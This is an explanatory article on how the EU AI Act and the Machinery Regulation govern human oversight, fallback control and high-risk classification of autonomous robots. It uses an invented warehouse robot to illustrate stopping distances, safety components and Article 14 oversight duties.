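# Human oversight and fallback control for autonomous robots under the EU AI Act

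## Autonomous robots and the EU laws on their safety

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves for some time without a person commanding each action. Such robots carry goods through warehouses, deliver linen and medicines in hospitals and weed fields, often close to people. Two European Union laws address the resulting dangers. The AI Act covers artificial intelligence in many sectors, and the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) covers machines with moving parts. Both concern whether someone can watch over a robot and stop it, and whether it stays safe when a sensor, a program or a radio link fails. Much of this law does not apply yet. The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, and the last of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems take effect on 2 August 2028.

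### What makes a robot autonomous

An autonomous robot works out its movements from sensor data as it goes, so neither its maker nor its user can list them beforehand. Many robots are not autonomous. The classic factory arm works behind a fence and repeats a path that an engineer programmed, so anyone who has read the program knows where the arm will be next. Autonomy is a matter of degree. A cart that follows a painted line and stops at obstacles has a little autonomy, but much less than a machine that finds its own way through a crowded aisle. The AI Act's definition of an AI system allows for this range. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the term covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy, which may adapt after deployment and which infer from their input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings.

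The EU's Machinery Regulation uses a narrower term, autonomous mobile machinery, which it defines as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions, in the area where it travels and works, without an operator's permanent involvement. The definition depends on safety functions, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. A robot that needs a person at a joystick to avoid collisions does not meet it, even if the robot plans its own tasks well.

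Engineers can write a controller (the software that turns sensor data into movement) as explicit rules that they can inspect, but nobody can fully verify in advance how a controller built with machine learning will behave. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the Machinery Regulation, the European Union describes machines that work on defined tasks in structured places but can learn new actions there, and expects later machines to cope with unstructured places such as construction sites. The recitals also single out self-evolving systems that perform safety functions. According to the recitals, these systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity might considerably increase both the probability and the severity of harm.

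### A robot among warehouse workers

This example uses an invented warehouse robot and illustrative figures. The robot has a wheeled base with an arm on top, and it fetches boxes from shelves in aisles where people also walk and work. It travels at up to 1.5 metres per second, roughly a brisk walking pace. A learned controller chooses its route and arm movements.

The robot has two separate systems for detecting people. Cameras feed an AI person detector, which can tell a worker from a stack of boxes and estimate where the worker is heading. A certified laser scanner low on the base measures the distance to its surroundings in one flat plane and triggers a stop when anything comes too close. The scanner cannot tell a person from a pallet, and it does not detect anything above or below its plane, such as the head of someone leaning in under the arm. However, engineers understand its failures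 well, and they understand the camera system's failures less well. One remote supervisor monitors twelve of these robots from a control room that may be in another building.

When the warehouse robot's software makes a mistake, the result can be a movement that a person has too little time to stop. If a bystander needs one second to notice the danger and press a stop button, a robot at full speed travels 1.5 metres before its brakes begin to act. With brakes that slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second, it needs another 75 centimetres to stop, so it reaches any worker standing two metres ahead. A bad recommendation on a screen can also do serious harm, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts job applications among high-risk uses. But a recruiter usually has minutes or days to question the ranking and look at the applications again.

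The remote supervisor is worse placed than the bystander. A supervisor who divides their attention evenly among twelve robots watches each one for five seconds in every minute. In the other 55 seconds, a robot at full speed can travel more than 80 metres.

Harm from a robot may also be irreversible, as with a crushed hand, whereas an employer can withdraw a rejection letter. Under the Machinery Regulation, when the Commission considers whether a category of machine needs stricter checks before sale, it must weigh how severe and how reversible the harm would be, how many people it could affect, how often and how long they are exposed, and what chance they have of avoiding it. Stopping a robot can also cause harm. An arm that loses power while holding a heavy box may drop it on someone's foot, so one of the requirements for control systems is that nothing the machine is holding may fall or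 fly off.

### How EU product safety law works

European product law follows an approach set out in a 1985 Council resolution. Legislation sets binding essential requirements and leaves most of the technical means to engineers. The Machinery Regulation's requirement for emergency stops is typical. The device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, but the regulation specifies no stopping time or distance.

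The manufacturer must first assess the risks of the machine's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must then remove hazards through the design or, where that is impossible, minimise the risks. Next, it must add protective measures against the remaining risks, and only then may it rely on warnings, training and protective equipment. For the warehouse robot, this might mean a lower top speed and a lighter arm, then the laser scanner, then instructions for the workers. The manufacturer cannot use a warning sign instead of the scanner just because the scanner is expensive. Where the state of the art falls short of an objective, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

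The figures and test methods come from standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested from one of the European standards organisations. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, products that conform to it have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer may choose another technical solution if the technical file demonstrates that the solution meets the requirements. This is harder because the manufacturer must make the whole case without the presumption.

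Someone must then check the product against the requirements, a step the law calls conformity assessment. For most machinery the manufacturer does this alone, because the European Union considers it best placed to judge a design and production process it knows in detail. But the manufacturer also has a product to sell, so for certain riskier categories the Machinery Regulation requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities designate to assess products before sale. Depending on the procedure, the notified body examines a specimen of the design, approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system, or verifies a single unit.

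The warehouse robot's safety components can fall under different assessment rules. Its laser scanner belongs to a listed category, protective devices that detect people. The scanner's manufacturer may assess it alone if it has followed harmonised standards, or common specifications (which the Commission can adopt when standards are missing), that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise a notified body has to take part. A safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning always needs a notified body. This applies to the AI person detector if its behaviour evolves in this way and the robot depends on it to keep people safe. If the robot's manufacturer builds such a detector into the robot, the notified body assesses only the detector, and the manufacturer assesses the rest of the machine.

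When the assessment succeeds, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the product's compliance, and affixes the CE marking. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, the marking means that the machine meets the health and safety requirements and can circulate freely in the internal market. In many cases no one outside the manufacturer has examined the product, though people often take the marking for official approval. If a notified body took part in one of the procedures above, its identification number follows the letters CE.

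The authorities get involved mostly after a machine is sold. The manufacturer must keep the technical documentation available to them for at least ten years, and the authorities can demand corrections, a withdrawal or a recall, even for a machine that meets every requirement but turns out to be dangerous. Other laws largely govern what happens on the warehouse floor. Member states may set rules that protect workers when they install or use machinery, as long as those rules do not permit changes to the machine that conflict with the Regulation.

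### The two laws and the people they address

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI by risk and places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. It also bans a few practices, imposes transparency duties on some systems, and leaves most AI alone. The European Commission counts AI safety components of products as high-risk, and gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Like machinery law, the Act combines requirements with standards, but the standards are late. Tristan Marcelin reports in the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

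The Machinery Regulation replaces Directive 2006/42/EC on 20 January 2027; until then, the directive governs new machines. A 2020 Commission report helped prompt the change by identifying gaps in how the older safety legislation dealt with artificial intelligence, connected devices and robotics. Under the regulation, software that performs a safety function counts as a safety component if a company sells it separately. The regulation also sets requirements for autonomous mobile machinery and uses the term "supervisor" for the person who watches over it. It does not apply to motor vehicles, military machines, machines for temporary research use in laboratories or most household appliances, though other rules cover some of them.

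The two laws apply to different people, or to the same people under different names. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines the provider as the person or body that markets an AI system under its own name, or first puts it to use under that name, after building it or commissioning someone else to build it. The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The company that trains the warehouse robot's controller and sells the robot under its brand is a provider, and the logistics firm that runs the warehouse is a deployer. If a software house sells the person detector under its own name, it is the provider of that system. The remote supervisor, who is given the job by the deployer, is neither a provider nor a deployer.

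In machinery law, a manufacturer is whoever makes a machine, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. A logistics firm also counts as a manufacturer if it builds robots for its own warehouses or substantially modifies a robot it has bought. A substantial modification is, roughly, an unplanned change that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk and calls for significant new protective measures. Otherwise the firm has no role comparable to the deployer's under the AI Act, because the Machinery Regulation's duties apply to manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors. This difference matters for oversight, which depends on how the firm using the robots chooses, trains and assigns its supervisors.

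Both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation can apply to a single robot. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French body that monitors occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects humans. In July 2026 an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

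### Oversight and fallback

Human oversight is the ability of assigned people to understand, monitor, override and stop a running AI system. Fallback is what the robot does when normal operation can no longer be trusted. It may slow down, stop, retreat or hand over to a person. For example, a remote supervisor exercises oversight by halting a robot after noticing on a screen that it is heading for a spill. If the robot brakes automatically because its laser scanner detects a leg, it is using fallback.

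Emergency stops and protective stops differ in the same way. A person triggers an emergency stop to avert or reduce danger, while a safety function such as the scanner triggers a protective stop automatically. The two can look identical to an observer because the robot halts in both cases, but they fail for different reasons. An emergency stop is useless if nobody is watching or the person watching hesitates. A protective stop works only if the designers foresaw the danger and a sensor detects it. For example, the scanner will not react to a drum leaking solvent on a high shelf, though a passing worker would smell it.

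*Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, an article in the Oslo Law Review, reads the Machinery Regulation as treating supervision as crucial for autonomous robots and finds that it also limits what a robot may teach itself. That reading is fair, but the Regulation does not let a manufacturer rely on the supervisor for basic safety. It requires the control system of autonomous mobile machinery to perform the safety functions itself, even while a remote supervisor is giving the machine orders. This seems necessary when one person supervises twelve robots. Emergency stop devices also may back up other safeguards but not replace them.

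Human oversight and fallback control are both needed when a robot hands over to a person. For example, a robot run by a learned controller might find an aisle blocked by a fallen rack, stop, and alert its supervisor, who is busy with another robot at the far end of the building. Nobody is in charge of the first robot for the next few minutes, so it needs a safe state, a condition in which it poses no unacceptable risk and which it can hold until someone intervenes. Standing still is often enough for a wheeled robot with an empty arm, but it may not be if the robot is holding a heavy box at head height or standing in front of a fire exit.

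## Which robots are high-risk and which law applies to them

The AI Act applies the high-risk label to AI systems, so one program inside a robot can be high-risk while another is not. A robot's autonomy, weight or speed is not enough to trigger the label. An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6(1), which covers AI that matters to the safety of a regulated product, or under Article 6(2), which covers the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as managing workers. For most robots that work near people, Article 6(1) is the first route to consider, and it depends on machinery law at almost every step.

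### The test in Article 6(1)

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before sale. Annex I includes the laws on machinery, toys, medical devices, lifts, radio equipment and vehicles.

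The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, is the most detailed official explanation of the test. According to the draft, AI can qualify as a safety component even if it is added after the product leaves the factory, through a software update or an add-on, or runs as a remote service. A route-planning service in a distant data centre could therefore be a safety component of the warehouse robots it directs. AI counts as a product in its own right when a company sells it separately and a product law covers it directly. Software can meet both conditions under the Machinery Regulation, for example when a software company sells a person detector to several robot makers.

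The test applies only to AI systems. The definition quoted in the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a model frozen after training can still be an AI system. If the warehouse robot's laser scanner only compares measured distances with limits that an engineer has set, it infers nothing in the Act's sense, so the AI Act does not apply to it.

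### What counts as a safety component

The European Union rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction may endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The old definition included both grounds but did not define "safety function", and legislators feared that it would cover too many systems.

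They also excluded AI that users rely on solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. But another paragraph overrides this exclusion for any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. The override does not mention property, although the definition does, so an optimisation program that could at worst crush boxes in an empty warehouse seems to fall outside the category.

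The provider largely controls the outcome on the first ground, because it decides what the system is for. The instructions, technical documentation and sales material are evidence of that purpose. A company that advertises its camera software as protection for workers will find it hard to argue later that the software only improves efficiency. The European Commission gives the example of an AI vision system that detects people in a robot cell (the enclosed area around an industrial robot) and triggers a safe stop or a lower speed to prevent injury. AI that supervises another safety system also has a safety function. An AI monitor that triggers a stop when a learned controller behaves abnormally would therefore be a safety component itself.

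On the second ground, AI can be a safety component whatever the provider intended. Failure includes missed detections, false alarms, late outputs and performance that drifts over time. The danger must be more than theoretical and must arise in the product as built. In one of the Commission's examples, AI on a farm machine decides where to spray chemicals. Even if the provider only wants to save chemicals, the AI can be a safety component if it might spray someone nearby. A field robot's harvest-forecasting AI would normally not be a safety component.

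This test is easy to apply to the warehouse robot's person detector but harder to apply to its learned controller. The detector has a protective purpose if the robot relies on it to avoid people. The controller's purpose is to fetch boxes quickly, but a malfunction could swing the arm into someone's head. Its provider might argue that a controller failure endangers nobody because the laser scanner would stop the robot first. That argument is fairly good for the wheeled base but weak for the arm, because the scanner covers only one flat plane near the floor. The Commission treats the system's architecture and failure modes as the main evidence of whether a malfunction would endanger people, which suggests that a well-designed fallback could affect the legal classification as well as the physical risk. However, the draft gives no rule for how much weight to give an independent safeguard.

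The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly, as something that a company sells separately and that the machine does not need in order to function. The learned controller does not meet this definition, because it comes with the robot and the robot cannot move without it. In the Commission's view, only the AI Act's definition matters for Article 6(1), so the controller may be a safety component under the AI Act even though it is not one under the Machinery Regulation.

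### When machinery law requires an outside assessor

The Commission's robot-cell example shows only that a vision system can meet the first condition. Whether the system is high-risk also depends on the product law's assessment rules. For machinery, which rule applies depends on whether and where the product is listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation (a different list from Annex I of the AI Act). A notified body must always assess products in Part A. It must also assess products in Part B unless the manufacturer has followed standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. Manufacturers assess machines outside the list themselves.

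Neither part mentions robots. The list includes circular saws, presses and vehicle lifts, but a mobile robot or a robot arm can be covered only through its safety systems. Part A contains "self-evolving" safety components that use machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. Part B contains protective devices that detect people, and logic units that ensure safety functions. A robot whose protective functions all run on conventional, built-in electronics is in neither part. Its learned controller may well be a safety component in the AI Act's sense, but the second condition fails, so the controller is not high-risk under Article 6(1), even if it is the most powerful AI in the robot.

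The European Commission treats AI in Part B products as high-risk, although it is odd to say that the law requires a third-party assessment when manufacturers can avoid a notified body by following standards. It argues that the decisive fact is that the legislators subjected these products to closer scrutiny, either by an outside body or through mandatory use of harmonised standards. In the Commission's view, a manufacturer's choice of procedure does not affect the risk class. The draft cites a recital in the new Toy Safety Regulation that states the same rule for toys.

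The July amendment weakens any objection by a manufacturer that a recital about toys cannot change the words of Article 6(1) for machines. Article 43 of the AI Act now sets conditions under which the maker of a product with high-risk AI may still assess it without a notified body. If the availability of self-assessment took a product out of the high-risk category, those conditions would never apply. The European Union has also settled that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body when the product law allows self-assessment.

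The guidelines are not final. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July 2026, and according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*, adoption was due by the end of the year. There was no sign of adoption by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, lists a draft template for fundamental rights assessments among recent developments, but not the guidelines. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's reading (*EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*).

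The Commission also has to update the draft, which quotes the pre-July definition of a safety component. This change should be simple, because the new legal definition of a safety function is almost the same as the draft's explanation.

### Self-evolving safety systems

Part A covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines that contain such systems. "Self-evolving" is undefined, and the classification of many robots now depends on what it means. The term clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning in the warehouse. But many manufacturers train a model, test it, freeze it and install the same version in every robot, and it is unclear whether a frozen model is self-evolving.

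The certification company Intertek (2025) describes this gap and notes that the question affects virtually every AI system in machinery. Its *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* applies a broad test based on whether a system is inherently adaptable. Even a model trained beforehand may qualify if it behaves adaptively during operation. IBF Solutions, a consultancy on CE marking, goes further and treats the wording about self-evolving behaviour as the Regulation's definition of AI. Intertek's reading may be right, but the company stands to gain if more products need outside assessment, which is a reason to check the Regulation's text closely.

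The text favours a narrower reading. If every trained model were self-evolving, the word "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". The Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that might arise during a machine's lifecycle as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. This describes behaviour that changes after the sale, and a frozen model's behaviour does not change in that way. It reacts differently to different images, but a laser scanner also reacts differently to different distances. If reacting to input counted as evolving, the term would have no limit. IBF Solutions' reading is also weakened by its reliance on a passage that is about risk assessment and does not define AI.

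The purpose of the category supports the broad reading. The European Union reserves Part A for products with a serious inherent risk and some further problem, such as a lack of standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risk. A frozen neural network has these problems too, because engineers cannot fully verify it in advance and freezing it does not make its errors easier to predict. The recitals to the Regulation raise concerns about opacity and dependence on data, which apply as much to a frozen model as to one that keeps learning.

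The narrow reading seems better, because the legislators chose a word about change and used it consistently. But the Commission does not appear to have taken a position, so a manufacturer that relies on it takes a risk. Some cases are hard on either reading. If the manufacturer retrains the detector every month and sends the new version to all its robots, the behaviour evolves, but only because the manufacturer changes it, and each version is frozen while in use. A detector that adjusts its own sensitivity to the lighting in each aisle changes much less, yet it fits the phrase "partially self-evolving" more easily.

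The practical effect on the warehouse robot's person detector is large, and it also depends on who sells the detector:

- If the robot maker builds in a detector that keeps learning, Part A covers the detector, so it is high-risk.
- If a software house sells the detector separately, it is probably on the list in any case. A learning detector belongs in Part A and a frozen one in Part B, as a device that detects people. On the Commission's reading both are high-risk.
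- If the robot maker builds in a frozen detector of its own, and the narrow reading is correct, no category seems to apply. The maker assesses the whole robot itself, and the detector is not high-risk under Article 6(1), even though people's safety depends on it.

The last result is hard to defend as policy. Two robots could run identical frozen software and protect people equally well, but only the one with a bought-in detector would contain high-risk AI. The result also gives manufacturers a reason to freeze their models. That may be good for safety, since a frozen model stays the same as the one the engineers tested, but it doesn't make the tests any better.

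### From Section A to Section B

Even when a robot's AI is high-risk, the AI Act's requirements may not apply to it directly. This depends on which section of the Act's Annex I covers the product. For products in Section A, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, they take effect only once the EU has put them into the product's own law. The EU moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026, citing possible overlap between the AI Act and machinery law and the need for simpler rules.

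Article 14 on human oversight and the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems therefore do not directly bind the maker of a warehouse robot. The high-risk classification still matters because Article 6(1) continues to apply to machinery and determines which AI systems the future delegated acts under the Machinery Regulation will cover. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but the delegated acts need not apply until 2 August 2028. For about eighteen months, robot makers may therefore have to meet the Regulation's existing rules on control systems and supervision without any added requirements for high-risk AI.

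Medical devices and toys remain in Section A. From 2 August 2028, the maker of a surgical robot with high-risk AI will have to comply directly with Article 14. Medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess such robots. Notified bodies that already work under that law may also check compliance with the AI requirements if they have shown the necessary competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

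The Act applies directly to Section A products, but a new paragraph, Article 2(13), allows the Commission to limit specific duties, including those in Article 14, where the product's own law gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission must adopt the delegated acts setting these limits by 2 August 2027, and they may not reduce the overall level of protection. Until then, makers of surgical robots and toys will not know exactly which of the Act's duties apply to them.

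It is also uncertain whether makers of toys with high-risk AI will be able to assess them without a notified body. A manufacturer may do so only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the AI Act's technical requirements and the manufacturer has followed them. The only harmonised standard available by October 2026 covers quality management, a duty separate from those requirements. If no other standard or common specification were available in August 2028, a notified body would have to assess every such toy.

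The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin to apply, until their design changes significantly. According to a recital, the exemption covers the type and model, not just the units already sold. If a company sells one unit of a surgical robot in June 2028, it can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It is not obvious whether a public hospital is a public authority for this purpose.

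The exemption is of little use to makers of warehouse robots, because it removes duties under the AI Act, whereas theirs will come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has not yet decided whether the delegated acts will exempt existing models. The Machinery Regulation's own transitional rule protects products placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027, but does not mention types or models.

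| Date | What applies | Importance for robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's definitions, its duty to support AI literacy (Article 4) and most of its bans (Article 5) | An employer may not use a robot's cameras to read workers' emotions, with narrow exceptions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including transparency (Article 50) | People must know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious |
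| 2 December 2026 | New bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; marking of output from older generative systems | Little |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation | New safety rules for autonomous mobile machinery; notified bodies for self-evolving safety systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III | Robots that evaluate workers |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products; latest date for the machinery delegated acts | Surgical robots and toys under the AI Act; warehouse robots and humanoids under machinery law |
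| 2 August 2030 | End of the exemption for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Possibly surgical robots in public hospitals |

### Robots that manage workers

Moving machinery to Section B does not affect Annex III. Article 2(2), which exempts machinery from most of the AI Act, applies only to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). An AI system that is high-risk because of its use in employment therefore stays fully under the Act, including Article 14, even if it runs on a machine.

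Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, and AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A warehouse robot could easily acquire such a function. Its cameras already record the aisles, and its software logs how long each person takes to load it. If the deployer buys a feature that turns this information into a score for each worker, the scoring system is high-risk from 2 December 2027, even if the robot is physically safe and a notified body has approved its brakes.

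Whether a robot that assigns work falls under Annex III depends largely on how it assigns that work. A robot that sends the next box to whoever is nearest uses no personal traits, so it probably falls outside Annex III. One that gives heavy boxes to workers who have lifted quickly in the past is covered. The Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm. A provider that uses this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and scoring individual workers is clearly profiling.

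Both routes can apply to the same system. A single vision model might detect workers so that the robot can stop, and also measure their pace for a manager. For Section A products, EU law requires the provider of such a system to follow the assessment procedure in the product's own law. There is no equivalent rule for Section B products. Read literally, Article 2(2) would exempt the worker-scoring model from most of the AI Act because the model also has a role in machine safety. This is very unlikely to be the intention, and a provider can avoid the problem by keeping the two functions in separate systems.

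### What the word "only" leaves out

Article 2(2) raises the same difficulty more generally. For AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) and related to a Section B product, "only" the following apply: Article 6(1) itself, a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and deal with transition and review. The articles on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test programmes) also apply once the product law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. Articles 4, 5 and 50 are not on the list.

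Articles 4, 5 and 50 could all matter for robots. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate their systems, though since July 2026 they do not have to guarantee any particular level. Article 5 bans certain practices, including emotion recognition at work. Article 50 sets transparency duties, under which banks have to tell customers when they use chatbots (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). A robot that talks to visitors raises the same issue.

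Taken literally, "only" has the strange result that a robot's AI escapes the literacy duty, the bans and the transparency duties if it is dangerous enough to be high-risk. AI that is not high-risk remains subject to all three, because Article 2(2) does not mention it. Suppose a person detector in a warehouse robot also reports to the employer which workers look bored. The ban on emotion recognition applies if the detector is frozen and not high-risk under Article 6(1), but on a literal reading it does not apply if the detector keeps learning and is therefore high-risk. The bans have applied to robots since February 2025, so a robot's AI might be subject to them now and escape them on 2 August 2028, when Article 6(1) begins to apply to products.

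The literal reading still has solid support. According to a recital to the 2026 amendment, the Act's application to machinery should be limited to the provisions listed in Article 2(2). Legislators added several articles to that list in July 2026, but not Articles 4, 5 or 50. They also left out of the new article on real-world testing for Section B products a paragraph that expressly preserves the Article 5 bans in the Section A version. The delegated acts will not fill the gap either, because they are not required to reflect these three articles.

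However, the amendment's stated aim was to avoid overlaps with machinery law, and the Machinery Regulation has no ban on emotion recognition that the AI Act could overlap with. Another recital describes Section B systems as not directly subject to the Act "for most purposes", which is looser than "only". A court would probably be reluctant to conclude that the legislators had legalised a banned practice by moving an entry from one list to another.

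In many robots the problem will not arise, because Article 2(2) exempts an AI system, not the whole robot containing it. If a robot has a high-risk person detector and a separate voice assistant, the assistant is still subject to Article 50. This helps less when one large model handles a robot's vision, speech and movement. There appears to be no court ruling or Commission guidance on the three articles, so the recitals are the closest thing to an authoritative reading so far. Manufacturers and deployers would be wise to act as though the bans and transparency duties apply, since complying costs little and most of them do not want to use emotion recognition on their workers.

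### Six robots compared

Where a robot is used can change which law covers it. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU directives on low-voltage equipment or radio equipment cover them, which rules out a typical home robot vacuum with Wi-Fi. The radio equipment directive is listed in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, but it lets manufacturers assess ordinary safety risks themselves. If a product needs outside assessment only for other reasons, such as interference with radio signals, the European Union has made clear that this does not count towards high-risk status. The vacuum's AI is therefore not high-risk, even if a navigation error could send it down the stairs towards someone. A larger version for cleaning airports is not a household appliance and would normally fall under the Machinery Regulation.

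A humanoid in a factory has the same legal status as the warehouse robot, since machinery law has no category for machines with legs. It is harder to classify in practice because one learned model may control walking, balance, parts handling and avoiding people, and it is difficult to say which of these are safety functions. Balance seems to be one if a fall could injure a worker. If the model also keeps learning on the job, a notified body may have to assess nearly all of the robot's control software.

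A toy's AI may have nothing to do with safety. The European Commission gives the example of a connected toy that recommends music, which is not high-risk. Classifying a robot toy that drives around by itself requires examining what happens when its AI fails.

| Robot | Law | Date | Doubtful point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Machinery Regulation, with added requirements through delegated acts if its AI is high-risk | 20 January 2027; delegated acts by 2 August 2028 | Whether a frozen person detector is "self-evolving" |
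| Surgical robot | Medical device law and, for its high-risk AI, the AI Act directly | AI Act requirements from 2 August 2028 | How far the Commission will limit Article 14 and other duties under Article 2(13) |
| Robot toy | Toy safety law, and the AI Act directly if its AI is high-risk | AI Act requirements from 2 August 2028 | Whether a failure of the AI could endanger a child |
| Home vacuum | Radio equipment or low-voltage law; the AI Act's general rules but not its high-risk requirements | Already in application | Whether a given model is a domestic appliance or a commercial machine |
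| Humanoid in a factory | Machinery Regulation, with added requirements through delegated acts if its AI is high-risk | 20 January 2027; delegated acts by 2 August 2028 | Which parts of a single learned model perform safety functions |
| Robot that scores workers | AI Act directly for the scoring; Machinery Regulation for the machine | 2 December 2027 for the scoring; 20 January 2027 for the machine | Whether Article 2(2) exempts the scoring if the same AI system also keeps people safe |

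## What Article 14 means by human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. It will apply to warehouse robots only through the delegated acts under the Machinery Regulation, but it is the best guide to what those acts will contain. The wording seems settled for now, since the European Commission's *Article 14* page labels passages that the 2026 amendment changed and labels none in this article.

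### Effective oversight of the remaining risks

Paragraph 1 requires that "natural persons" (human beings, not companies) be able to oversee the system effectively for as long as it is in use, with suitable interface tools. The overseer can use software to help monitor a robot, but must be human. A provider that tests a robot thoroughly before sale has not met the duty if nobody can follow what the robot is doing in a warehouse a year later.

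Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as workers riding on the robot's base. It is meant "in particular" for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. For example, the person detector might miss people in reflective vests when low sun comes through the loading doors. The provider must improve the detector as far as those other requirements demand, and oversight then helps with the remaining errors.

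Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system when technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Built-in measures could include a live camera view and a remote stop function. Deployer measures could include limiting each person to watching six robots, or requiring someone to walk to a stopped robot and look around before restarting it. The provider must identify both kinds before sale. If the provider tested its control-room software with six robots per person, a logistics firm that assigns twelve is exceeding what the provider has shown to work.

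Spain's AI supervisory authority, AESIA (2025), says in its non-binding guide to Article 14 that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the other checks and governance must be. On this view, a more autonomous robot needs more than a more attentive overseer.

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. It could apply to a security robot that recognises faces.

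### Five abilities in the control room

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the warehouse example, the overseer is the remote supervisor of twelve robots.

The overseer must understand the system's capacities and limitations and be able to monitor it, including to detect anomalies. This depends partly on the instructions, which should state, for instance, that the detector often misses people half hidden behind shrink-wrapped pallets, and partly on the control-room display. Twelve camera windows of equal size would not show the overseer where to look. A better display puts the robot that most needs attention first, such as one that has braked five times as often as the others since morning, and shows how old each picture is.

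Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names and that, to their knowledge, no earlier EU law mentions one. The Act stresses this bias for systems that give recommendations. Fleet software for mobile robots gives one whenever it displays "aisle clear" and asks the overseer to approve a restart.

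AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes so that trainers can see who catches them. It would limit the mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in live operation could lead to a real one. In a warehouse, the test might use a closed-off aisle with a mannequin on the floor and a screen that shows the aisle as clear. Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch in the law because only the provider has a duty to enable awareness of automation bias, yet the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace and depends on motivation and organisation as well as design.

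A robot's output is mostly movement, which an onlooker can see but may not understand. To interpret it correctly, as paragraph 4(c) requires, the overseer needs to know where the robot is about to go and what it has detected nearby. The display could show the planned path for the next few seconds and outline everything the detector has classified as a person. It should also give the reason for each halt. If the scanner triggered a protective stop, the overseer should check the floor around the robot, but if the controller couldn't find a route, the robot may only need a new route.

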